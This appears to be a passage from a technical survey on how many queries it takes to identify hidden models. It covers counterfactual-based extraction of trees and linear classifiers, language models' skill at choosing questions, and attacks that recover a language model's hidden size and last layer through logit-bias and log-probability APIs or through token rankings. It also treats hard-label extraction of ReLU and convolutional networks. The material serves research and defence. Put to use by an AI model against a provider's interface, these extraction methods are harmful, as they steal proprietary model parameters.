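Suppose the tree with 20 required values needs some features to be present and others to be absent. If the asker submits an input with every feature absent, the counterfactual adds exactly the features that must be present. If the asker submits an input with every feature present, the counterfactual removes exactly those that must be absent. These two queries reveal all 20 values, which could take up to a million queries without counterfactuals.

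*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives a method for recovering any decision tree. The method queries the centre of a region and receives the nearest point in that region with a different label. It splits the region at the boundary this point reveals, then does the same to each piece. If a region has no such point, all of it has one label. The interface must therefore let the user restrict the search to a chosen region, which an ordinary explanation service need not do.

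Let sᵢ be the number of different values at which the tree splits feature i. Khouna and colleagues state that the number of queries is at most of the order of the product of the sᵢ, leaving out unused features. If n splits are spread over p features, this is at most of order (n/p)ᵖ. These short forms hide a factor that grows quickly with the number of features. The more detailed formula in their analysis gives a worst case of

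2(s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(sₚ + 1) − 1.

An eight-by-eight chessboard has seven splits in each direction and takes 127 queries. With 20 features and one split in each, the product of the sᵢ is only 1, but the detailed formula gives about 2.1 million queries. The trees in the experiments, trained on data such as income and credit records, were much easier to extract. The method needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier exact attack, which relied on the interface revealing the end point each input reached.

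For linear classifiers, the number of queries depends on the distance measure used to define the "nearest" counterfactual. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) compares factual queries, which return only the label, with ordinary counterfactual queries and with robust ones, whose result stays the same under small changes to the input.

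| What the interface returns | Queries with p features | With 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | grows with log(1/ε), approximate recovery | depends on ε |
| Counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual, largest or total change | p + 1 | 51 |
| Robust counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1, plus 1 label | 2 |
| Robust counterfactual, largest or total change | p + 1, plus p + 1 labels | 102 |

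For ordinary counterfactuals, these numbers recover the boundary, and one label then shows which side is "yes".

For the boundary 2x − y = 3 and the input (3, 0), the nearest boundary point by straight-line distance is (1.8, 0.6). The shortest route to a line is perpendicular to it, so this one answer gives both the line's direction and its position. If distance means the largest change in any feature, the answer is (2, 1). Both features change by 1, which shows the signs of their weights but not their sizes. A second query at (−1, 1) returns (1, −1), and the line through the two answers is the boundary.

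Otto and colleagues assume that the asker can submit any real numbers and that the interface returns the exact nearest point. For robust counterfactuals, the asker must also know the size of the safety margin. A service that rounds its answers or offers only an approximate counterfactual would reveal less.

### The cost of computation

Identifying a target has three separate requirements: enough information to determine it, enough queries to obtain that information, and enough computation to choose the queries and work out the target from the answers. A transcript can contain enough information to determine the target even if the asker has no practical way to compute the target from it.

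In a version of Mastermind where the player must find a hidden order of bottles, Subercaseaux proves that deciding whether any order fits a given transcript is NP-hard, even if successive guesses differ in at most three positions. A fast method for every case of an NP-hard problem would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them. However, a fast randomised method exists for this game if each guess differs from the last by at most one swap. Martinsson and Su avoid the difficulty by choosing guesses whose answers are easy to combine, so their method needs few guesses and runs quickly.

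Choosing the queries can also be hard. Suppose an asker has a list of candidates and a list of yes-or-no tests, and wants the smallest set of tests that gives every candidate a different pattern of answers. Telling 1,000 candidates apart takes at least 10 tests, and there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 tests from 10,000. *Parameterized Study of the Test Cover Problem* (2012) credits Michael Garey and David Johnson with proving that this problem is NP-hard. *(Non-)existence of Polynomial Kernels for the Test Cover Problem* (2012) reports that a fast method can still find a set whose size is within a factor of order log n of the smallest, where n is the number of candidates. No fast method can do substantially better unless every problem in the class NP has a fast solution.

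*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) applies this result to audits of private models. The auditor checks for unfair treatment by comparing a model's outputs for people from different groups. Ajarra and Basu prove that deciding whether a limited number of these comparisons can distinguish all the candidate models is NP-complete, and they present this as a computational barrier to copying the model.

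The proof shows only that the smallest fixed set of queries is hard to find. This difficulty doesn't stop an attacker who can make a few more queries than the minimum. The proof assumes a finite list of candidates and allowed queries, so an attacker with a large enough query budget could make every allowed query and look up the matching candidate. An adaptive attacker could also choose, at each step, the query that divides the remaining candidates most evenly, which requires only counting.

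## How well AI systems choose their queries

The minimum numbers of queries in the previous sections assume an asker who always finds a good question. AI systems that choose their own questions often need more queries because they ask questions whose answers reveal little, draw the wrong conclusions from the answers, or stop asking too early.

### Expected information gain

The *expected information gain* of a question is the average number of bits its answer will provide, given what the asker already knows. It is the leakage per query, calculated before the answer arrives.

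Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidates. If a yes-or-no question is true of 500 of them, either answer halves the list, so the expected gain is 1 bit. If it is true of only 100, there is a 10% chance of a "yes", which provides 3.32 bits, and a 90% chance of a "no", which provides only 0.152. The expected gain is

0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits.

Ten questions are enough to find the target if each one splits the remaining candidates 50:50. If each splits them 90:10 instead, the uncertainty left after ten questions is, on average, the same as having 39 equally likely candidates.

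Noise reduces the information gained from each question. If 10% of answers are wrong at random, a yes-or-no question with 50:50 odds yields 0.531 bits, and one with 90:10 odds yields 0.21. Always picking the question with the highest expected information gain is a good rule, but it doesn't guarantee the shortest search because it doesn't account for later questions.

### Questions that reveal little

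*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, October 2025) measured the expected information gain of questions in a two-player version of Battleship. A "Captain" tries to sink ships hidden on an 8 × 8 board, with up to 15 yes-or-no questions and 40 shots. A "Spotter" sees the ships and answers the questions. After 42 people played 126 games, three language models played as Captain on the same boards, always with GPT-5 as the Spotter. The calculations assumed that 10% of the Spotter's answers were wrong, which limited the expected gain to 0.531 bits per question.

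Redundant questions, which have an expected gain of zero, made up 18.5% of those asked by Llama 4 Scout, a small model from Meta, and 14.6% of those asked by OpenAI's GPT-4o. People and GPT-5 rarely asked them.

Grand and colleagues then had each model propose up to ten questions per turn and translate them into short programs. They ran the programs on a sample of boards that fitted the evidence so far, and asked the question with the highest expected information gain. This Bayesian sampling cut the share of redundant questions to 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 1.2% for GPT-4o. It raised the expected gain per question by up to 0.227 bits, to as much as about 0.50 bits, or 94.2% of the ceiling. That percentage applies to single questions, not to how close a whole game came to the fewest possible turns.

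### Answers that the model fails to use

Grand and colleagues scored each game from 0 to 1 by how well the Captain's shots matched the ships. Better questions alone raised the scores of the two weaker models by less than 0.03. When the sampled boards also determined whether to ask or shoot, and where to aim, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782. GPT-5 scored 0.716 without help and gained no significant benefit from sampled questions or shots, perhaps because it was already doing something similar. In MIT News' *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* (2026), co-author Valerio Pepe says that expert human players are still hard for any of the models to beat.

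*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with algorithms that approximate ideal Bayesian inference. The hidden targets were short programs, rules for generating strings of symbols, and equations. Given random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, while the Bayesian algorithms kept improving up to 100.

GPT-4o did better when it could choose further queries itself, though its queries were not always more informative than random ones. When Geng and colleagues gave it the same queries and answers as a finished list, it scored lower than when it had chosen the queries itself. Part of the benefit therefore came from forming and testing guesses, which the finished list didn't require. Of 20 failures on programs, 17 involved needlessly complicated theories, while 16 of 20 failures on equations involved overlooked evidence.

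Newer models did much better on BBQ-Bench, a set of 20 hidden functions of numbers or strings that Wu, Zhang and Zhang built in autumn 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 92.5%, and several models beat a baseline of 12 first-year MIT students. The comparison isn't quite fair to the students, who had to describe each function, while the models only had to predict its output for a set of test inputs. The models could also use the test inputs as clues. GPT-5.1 apparently worked out one rule, whether a string contains "ab", by noticing how many test strings contained it.

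Gemini 3 Pro found the cubic 6x³ − 9x² + 2x + 3 in four queries, the minimum for a cubic with arbitrary coefficients. Someone who knew that the coefficients were small whole numbers could have found it with one query, at x = 1,000. The function's value there is 5,991,002,003, which is 6 billion minus 9 million plus 2 thousand plus 3.

Poor choice of queries and poor use of the answers can reinforce each other, as they did for GPT-4.1, an older model. The hidden function moved the alphabetically lowest letter of a string forward by one place in the alphabet, the second lowest by two, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept submitting strings whose letters were in alphabetical order, and concluded that the shift depended on a letter's position in the string. Both rules give the same output for such strings, so these queries could not show which rule was correct. Its 19th query was the first to use an unsorted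 string, and the output contradicted its conclusion, but GPT-4.1 did not notice.

GPT-4.1 seemed to do worse on this function with more data. With only the examples supplied at the start, it guessed the rule in 13 of 200 attempts. When Wu and colleagues let it make up to 50 queries but withheld its notes from earlier rounds, it succeeded once in 219 attempts, and that success came before its first query.

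### Stopping too early

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on problems with missing facts. The models could request one fact at a time and decide when to answer. They nearly always recognised that something was missing, but underestimated how much. In logic problems that lacked two facts, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. They often answered before they had enough facts to determine the answer, although they usually had turns left.

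An irrelevant first question did comparatively little harm. If the second question was relevant, 12 of 14 models gathered enough facts at a rate at most five percentage points lower than when the first was relevant. Success on the harder problems depended more on continuing to ask questions than on the relevance of the first one.

To separate skill at asking questions from skill at guessing the answer, Huang and colleagues also gave several models the same finished games of Twenty Questions and asked each model to name the target. Stronger models were right more often.

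A model can use its whole query budget and still stop exploring too early. In *Failing to Explore* (January 2026), JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues hid one tall, narrow peak among several lower ones on a curve and let models measure the height at 48 points. GPT-5 reached 72% of the maximum height on average, compared with 97% for a simple program that spread 80% of its measurements across the curve and then searched around the highest point it had found. The models often settled on a lower peak and used most of their remaining queries near it.

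GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in this study, so it would probably have scored higher with more. However, more reasoning did not reliably help the smaller models. It raised GPT-5 nano from 31% to 48% but lowered GPT-5 mini from 77% to 58%.

JafariRaviz and colleagues also divided the 48 queries among separate runs and kept the best result. On a second task, a search for high values in a branching tree, using four runs of 12 queries raised GPT-5's score from 63% to 94% of the maximum. A model that chose its queries perfectly would gain nothing from splitting them up, because a single run could make all the same queries, so the improvement shows how inefficiently the single run used its queries.

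### What code and lists of hypotheses repair

Writing code helps models read evidence accurately. Grand and colleagues tested 15 models as Spotters and found that having them reason and write a program to check the board raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 90.9%, close to the human figure of 92.5%.

Code alone helps much less with choosing queries. In *LLM-AutoSciLab*, Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini a limited number of simulated experiments to find hidden scientific laws. In results from May 2026, the model recovered the correct form of 6.5% of the physics laws without code and 7.4% with it. It recovered none of the chemical laws either way.

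Kabra and colleagues' own system, LLM-AutoSciLab, keeps an explicit list of competing hypotheses and runs the experiment for which their predictions differ most. Separate software fits the hypotheses to the data. With the same language model, the system recovered 67.6% of the physics laws and 35.1% of the chemical ones. It recovered substantially fewer when the researchers stopped using the hypotheses to choose experiments, so the fitting software doesn't explain the whole gain.

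The strongest competing systems that chose their own experiments needed 2.6 to 3.1 times as many queries to match this system in physics, 2.3 to 2.5 times as many in chemistry, and 3.9 to 4.6 times as many for networks of interacting genes. These multiples are rough. The main text gives multiples of 5.2 to 14.4 across the three subjects for language models working alone or with code, but the appendix gives 2.75 to 2.92 for physics and no multiple above 7.4 in any subject. The two parts also give different query budgets for chemistry, 20 in one and 60 in the other.

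In *Model Discovery Agent* (August 2026), Murphy uses the language model GPT-5.6 Luna only to propose hypotheses, while Bayesian code weighs them and chooses the experiments. Murphy reported that this system needed less data than rival methods, but the advantage varied. In a test on three chemical laws, Murphy's system and LLM-AutoSciLab each met the accuracy threshold on two after 15 experiments.

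A model can also learn to keep such a list itself. Li, Chang and Garcia (*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, November 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to imitate a program that tracks the probability of every candidate and asks the question with the highest expected gain. In one task, the model had to find a secret word among 40, using feedback on each letter of its guesses. The untrained model averaged 32 attempts, more than the 20.5 it would take on average to try the words in order. Training reduced this to 3.4, compared with 2.3 for the program.

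Li and colleagues found that copying the program's questions was sometimes enough. On hidden logic circuits, where the answers directly reveal most of the target, this raised full recovery from 0% to 92%. Having models write down the probabilities too raised it only to 93%. On tasks where the final answer required more inference, models that copied only the questions gathered plenty of information but failed to use it, and writing down the probabilities helped substantially. The skill did not carry over to a type of task absent from training.

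An explicit list of candidates can also keep the asker from stopping too early, because the asker can continue until only one fits. This works only if the true answer is on the list.

### Results from late 2026

*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, September 2026) tested six models on a guessing game. The questioner saw between 4 and 1,024 Wikipedia paragraphs and had to identify one of them, with only as many yes-or-no questions as it takes to halve the list down to a single candidate. A second copy of the same model saw only the target paragraph and answered the questions. If the answers were correct, the questioner could win every game by sorting the titles alphabetically and halving the list with each question.

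| Model | "Yes" answers to first question | Estimated bits | Games won, of 68 | Won with 1,024 paragraphs, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 1.00 | 56 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 0.98 | 55 | 6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 34% | 0.93 | 51 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 1.00 | 49 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 44% | 0.99 | 45 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 0.76 | 28 | 1 |

Potash calculated the estimates in bits from each model's overall share of "yes" answers, so a score of 1.00 doesn't prove that the questions split the list evenly. A mixture of 90:10 and 10:90 questions also gives 50% "yes" overall, but each question yields only 0.469 bits. Claude Opus 5's low figure partly reflects wrong answers, because when it was the answerer it often said "no" to things stated in the paragraph's first sentence.

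The five leading models together won 55% of their games with 1,024 paragraphs, which corresponds to getting each of the ten rounds right about 94% of the time. Of their 84 losses across all sizes, 52 came from questions that failed to separate the target from the final guess, and 30 came from wrong answers. In the other two, the questioner chose a paragraph that the answers had ruled out. Poor use of answers was therefore rare among these models, though it had badly hurt the weaker Battleship players. The game fixes the number of questions, so it can't show whether these models would have stopped too early.

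Other recent benchmarks compare models with each other or with standard methods, not with the best possible choice of queries. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Nanjing University, October 2026) reports that agents with optimisation tools beat the best numerical optimisers in four of five domains under a fixed budget. *Beyond Accuracy* (November 2026) tests how well models choose experiments to identify a chemical reaction's mechanism. After five rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did better than both a Bayesian optimiser and a method that spreads experiments evenly. GPT-5.4 only matched the even-spread method, the stronger of the two baselines.

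In *Unsatz*, a November 2026 benchmark, agents investigate 80 hidden worlds without being told what form the underlying laws take. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while none of the other seven agents solved more than 24. Unused budget doesn't explain the difference, since DeepSeek and Kimi spent 90% of their budgets on average, close to GPT-6 Astra's 93%, but solved only about a third as many worlds.

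## Recovering a model's parameters from its outputs

Almost any set of different prompts can be used to recover a language model's parameters, because the model's last layer shapes every output in the same way. The number of queries needed depends mainly on how much of each output the interface returns.

### Why the outputs fill only d dimensions

A language model converts a prompt into a list of d numbers, its *hidden state*, where d is a few thousand in many large models. The last layer turns the hidden state into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 or more. Each token has its own d weights, and its score is the sum of the numbers in the hidden state, each multiplied by the corresponding weight. If W is the matrix with one row of weights per token and h is the hidden state, the scores are Wh.

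The model therefore computes 100,000 scores from a few thousand numbers, so the scores can't vary freely. Suppose d = 2 and the vocabulary has five tokens, A to E, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). A hidden state (x, y) gives the scores x, y, x + y, −2x and −2y. Three prompts might produce these outputs:

| Prompt | Hidden state | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
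| 1 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −10 |
| 3 | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 7 | −6 | −8 |

An outsider sees only the last five columns. The third row of scores is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, and every later row will also be a mixture of the first two. The *rank* of a matrix is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank stays at 2 however many prompts the outsider tries, so the outsider learns that d is 2.

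Interfaces usually return log-probabilities instead of scores. Each log-probability is the token's score minus a constant shared by every token in that answer. For the third prompt the constant is 7.07, so the log-probabilities are −4.07, −3.07, −0.07, −13.07 and −15.07. Their average is −7.07. Subtracting it recovers the exact scores because each column of weights in the example adds up to zero. In a real model, the same subtraction gives the scores relative to their average, and these still fill at most d dimensions.

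Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact mixture of the others. Researchers compute the matrix's *singular values*, which measure how widely the outputs spread in each independent direction, and look for the point where these values drop almost to zero. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six open models whose sizes are public. For five of them, the estimate was within one dimension of the true hidden size. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, because that model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

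Outsiders can use the same outputs to recover the last layer's weights, but only up to a change of coordinates in the hidden state, which leaves d² numbers unknown. If the model in the example had used (x + y, y) as its hidden state instead of (x, y), a different set of weights would have produced the same scores. Outsiders can also complete outputs they have only partly seen. In the example, the scores of A and B determine the other three.

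### Extracting part of OpenAI's models in 2024

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But it also accepted a *logit bias*, a number the caller could add to any token's score. A large enough bias brought any token into the top five. A caller could reconstruct the full list of scores by working through the vocabulary four tokens at a time, with a fifth as a fixed reference. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this took 25,000 queries per prompt.

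With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues used this approach on five of its models. Finding only the hidden size cost less than extracting the layer, because it requires scores for slightly more than d tokens instead of the whole vocabulary.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Queries to find the size | Cost of the size | Cost of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
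| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards.

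Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the model's true embedding size was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would push the estimate up. About 500 faulty outputs would explain the difference.

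The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights. In Llama 3 70B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a hidden size of 8,192, it has about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to also recover the layer before it, because the steps in between are not linear.

Both teams also worked out which restrictions would have stopped them. For a model with 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the output space would cost about $500 with log-probabilities and about $16,000 if the interface hid them but still accepted logit biases, because a caller could then learn only which token ranked highest. Carlini and colleagues found a method for the second kind of interface that needs about half as many queries, and calculated that no method could improve on it by more than a factor of two.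 Neither team knew of a way to recover full outputs without logit biases.

### What interfaces have returned since then

OpenAI had already blocked one extraction method in 2023, when it stopped letting callers request log-probabilities for the tokens of their own prompts. After Carlini and colleagues privately reported their results, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the extraction or make it more expensive.

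Accounts of what interfaces return in 2026 conflict. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return only the log-probability of the token the model picked and no longer accept biases. But *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models among those that return the top 20 values. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives 20 as the usual maximum, and *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) gives 5 or 20 as typical. OpenAI's rules differ from model to model, so each account may be right about some interfaces. In all four, callers get far less than the full vector.

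Even 20 log-probabilities are much less useful without a logit bias. The most likely tokens differ from one prompt to the next, so the matrix of outputs has many missing entries and its rank is hard to estimate. If the visible tokens have a total probability of 97%, the caller knows only that the rest of the vocabulary shares the other 3%.

Ellis and colleagues found a way to estimate the hidden size from one log-probability per answer. They used prompts that make the next token hard to predict, and sampled each prompt repeatedly until many of the same tokens had appeared under all of them. The log-probabilities of these shared tokens form a matrix with no missing entries. If every token were equally likely, their formula implies that a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden size of 4,096 would require about 3 billion samples. Real models favour some tokens heavily, and in practice the method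 needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost more than $200,000.

The results were also much less precise than the 2024 results. Across 32 open models, the estimated hidden size was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. The team also timed how quickly the first token arrived, which let them estimate the number of layers and parameters to within about 53% for models with more than 3 billion parameters. Restricting the interface therefore made the hidden size much harder to find, but did not hide it completely.

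Letting users set a logit bias is still risky even if the interface returns no probabilities. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used rounding errors from adding biases to recover scores that cannot be determined even from a full list of log-probabilities.

### From a flat space to an ellipsoid

Nearly all language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer. In the five-token example, the three hidden states have length 5, so they lie on a circle. The scores of A and B therefore always satisfy A² + B² = 25. The last layer can stretch and tilt this circle, so in general the outputs lie on an ellipse within their plane. With more dimensions, the ellipse becomes an *ellipsoid*.

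*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes using the ellipsoid to identify which model produced an output. Someone who knew only the plane could invent the scores 4, 4, 8, −8 and −8, which lie on it. But 4² + 4² is 32, not 25, so the model in the example could not have produced them. The researchers tested outputs from Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-oss, after adjusting each output to fit the other models' output spaces. The model that had produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. This held even against a version of Olmo 2 saved shortly before the end of training.

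Recovering the ellipsoid takes many more outputs than recovering the flat space that contains it. An ellipse in a plane has five unknown coefficients, so determining it takes five outputs, while determining the plane takes two. An ellipsoid in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients. For d = 4,096, recovering it takes about 8.4 million complete outputs, compared with about 4,100 for the flat space. The ellipsoid also determines about half of the d² numbers that the flat space leaves unknown.

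If the interface accepts biases but reveals only a few log-probabilities at a time, each output takes on the order of d queries. The asker also runs out of short prompts and must use longer ones, which adds a factor of log d. The total cost is therefore of order d³ log d. Finlayson and colleagues used OpenAI's September 2025 prices to estimate a cost of about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, assuming a hidden size of 4,650. For a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo, they estimated more than $16 million.

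The asker then has to fit an ellipsoid to the outputs. For a hidden size d of 4,096, this means solving 8.4 million equations in as many unknowns, with about 70 trillion coefficients in total. The best known methods take time of order d⁶, so doubling the hidden size multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues accurately recovered the ellipsoid of a model with a hidden size of 64 and timed fits for sizes up to 256. Going from 256 to 8,192, the hidden size of Llama 3 70B, would multiply the time by about a billion. They estimated that a fit at that size would take thousands of years on 64 processors, though they warn that extrapolating so far gives only a rough idea.

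Most of these figures describe the best known method. Only the number of outputs has a proven minimum. In the worst case, an asker needs on the order of d² outputs to find even one new point on the ellipsoid. With fewer, many ellipsoids fit the data, and for any new point the asker proposes, at least one of them doesn't contain it. The extra factor of d log d comes from the interface and would mostly disappear if each answer contained the full vector. Nobody has proved that fitting must take time of order d⁶, or that a forger has to fit the ellipsoid at all, so Finlayson and colleagues call the signature "forgery-resistant" instead of unforgeable. More broadly, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that existing theory can't yet quantify the fundamental limits of model extraction.

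### Token rankings

An interface could also hide the probabilities and return only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. In June 2026, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues showed in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that these rankings identify a model, and that complete rankings leak an approximation of its last layer.

A small hidden size makes most rankings impossible. In the five-token example, A and D always have opposite signs, and so do B and E. Whichever of A and D is negative must rank below whichever of B and E is positive, so A and D can never take the top two places. Ignoring ties, only 14 of the 120 orders can occur. In a real model, only an extremely small fraction of orders can occur, and two different models almost certainly have none of these in common.

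Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can check efficiently whether the model could have produced a given ranking. The researchers took 100 rankings from Pythia 70M, a small open model, and trained it for one more step, which changed each weight by at most 0.00012. The updated model could not have produced any of the 100 rankings. If someone published weights that they claimed were leaked from a private model, a few rankings from the real model would be enough to expose a fake.

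Forging this signature means building a different last layer that allows exactly the same rankings. The paper proves that this is NP-hard, even for a forger who knows every ranking the model can produce. As with the Mastermind variant in an earlier section, the proof concerns the hardest cases, and nobody knows how hard typical ones are. In a small experiment with a hidden size of 64, the researchers could rarely fit a new matrix to more than about 50 rankings. When they succeeded, the new matrix allowed none of 2,000 further rankings from the original matrix.

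An approximate copy of the layer is easier to get. Tokens with similar weights tend to rise and fall together in the rankings. The researchers treated each token's position as its score, computed singular values as before, and found Pythia 70M's hidden size and an approximation of its last layer. More rankings improved the approximation, but near-perfect accuracy seemed to require exponentially many.

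This result weakens the defence Carlini and colleagues suggested in 2024 of replacing the logit bias with a list of banned tokens. A caller who keeps banning the top token can read off the whole ranking, one token at a time. But Pythia has 50,304 tokens, so collecting 65,536 full rankings this way, as many as in one of the paper's tests, would take about 3.3 billion queries.

Shortening the rankings can preserve the signature without revealing the layer. Finlayson and colleagues suggest returning only the d most likely tokens, in order. For Pythia 70M, d is 512, and a ranking of that length is enough to distinguish the model from a sister model trained on nearly the same data. The layer they recovered from these short rankings matched the real one less closely than the sister model's own layer did, so an attacker would have gained nothing by extracting it. A limit of d tokens is still far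 above the 5 or 20 that interfaces typically return.

### What outsiders lose when providers hide probabilities

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers should keep log-probabilities open. A customer who has mapped a model's output space can check it again later and find out whether the provider has silently changed the model. The kind of change suggests its cause:

| What the customer observes | Likely cause |
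|---|---|
| Same scores, same output space | No update |
| Different scores, same output space | New hidden prompt, or further training that left the last layer alone |
| A simple, low-rank change in the output space | Fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds a small correction to the weights |
| A completely different output space | Fine-tuning of the whole model |

The third row is only a possibility for now, because the paper leaves an efficient test to future work. The same check can expose a company that sells another developer's open model as its own, even if the company adds a hidden prompt to disguise the model.

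Signatures could also help settle disputes. In the 2025 paper on ellipsoids, Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law that requires providers to share their model's ellipsoid with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful output and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the output's log-probabilities against the ellipsoid. All of these checks require log-probabilities or fairly long rankings.

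Preventing theft of the last layer is a fairly weak reason to hide log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer, and Finlayson and colleagues point out that knowing a rival's hidden size doesn't make anyone's own model better. There are stronger reasons to hide log-probabilities. *What do your logits know?* reports that the top 20 values were enough to recover some attributes of a model's input more often than chance, using as few as 100 examples. Log-probabilities also make it easier to reconstruct hidden prompts and to train imitations.

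### Networks that return only a label

An attacker can recover every layer of some networks, not just the last, even through an interface that returns only a label. The main examples are *ReLU networks*, which are much simpler than language models. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, sums the results and adds a constant called the bias. It outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise.

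A ReLU network's output is a linear function of its input as long as no neuron switches on or off. The boundary between two labels is therefore made of flat pieces and bends only where a neuron switches. An asker can use membership queries to find points on the boundary, with the same binary search that locates a linear classifier's boundary, and then follow the boundary to find the bends.

Each bend occurs where a neuron's total is exactly zero. Suppose the network has two inputs, x and y, and the same first-layer neuron causes bends at (1, 2) and (3, 0). The neuron must switch along the line x + y = 3, so its two weights are equal and its bias is −3 times either of them. Their scale doesn't matter, because the next layer can compensate for it. A separate test shows on which side of the line the neuron is active. Once the asker knows the whole first layer, they can calculate its outputs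 and apply the same method to the second layer, then to each later one.

Each halving search takes few queries, so the total depends on how many bends the asker must examine to see every neuron switch. Nicholas Carlini and others presented a method of this kind at the Eurocrypt conference in 2025 and argued that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of neurons and layers. They assumed that each neuron's bends would be reasonably easy to find.

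Ito, Miura and Todo showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (October 2025) that this assumption can fail in deep networks. They trained networks with 20 layers of up to 256 neurons each to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. In each layer, they looked for the neuron least likely to switch on or off on random inputs, and found that its probability of switching fell exponentially with depth. A neuron's share of the bends was roughly proportional to how often it switched, so someone with a million queries is unlikely to find a neuron that switches once in a billion inputs.

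A neuron that is almost always off can be ignored because it adds nothing to the output. One that is almost always on affects every later layer, but the asker never sees the bend that would reveal its weights. When Ito and colleagues left out a single neuron of this kind from the ninth layer, their estimates of the tenth layer's weights were slightly wrong. Collecting more bends reduced the error at first, but the error then levelled off. The number of queries needed to see the missing neuron switch could grow exponentially with depth.

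This exponential growth was measured on particular networks, and other methods may need fewer queries. Ito and colleagues describe a way around the problem that uses bends caused by neurons in the next layer to work out the effect of the missing neuron. This works because a neuron that is always on acts as a linear step, so its effect is visible in the layer after it. The recovered network gives the same outputs as the original unless one of the rarely switching neurons switches, so the asker would almost never notice a difference, even though they may never learn that neuron's exact weights.

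Ito and colleagues assume that the asker knows how many layers and neurons the network has. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) removed this assumption for convolutional networks, which process images. A convolutional neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, and neurons for different patches share the same weights. Suppose an asker recovers the weight vectors (2, −1, 0, 0), (0, 2, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 2, −1) for a row of four pixels. The positions of the zeros show that each patch is two pixels wide and starts one pixel after the previous one. The repeated values show that all three neurons share the weights 2 and −1.

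Liu and colleagues use patterns like these to identify the type of each layer, the size and spacing of its patches, and how it combines neighbouring results. The approach works whether the interface returns raw outputs or only labels, because both lead to the same weight vectors. It recovered the architecture of every network they tested, using only a few extra queries. But it starts from the weight vectors that existing extraction methods produce, so it can work only where they do.

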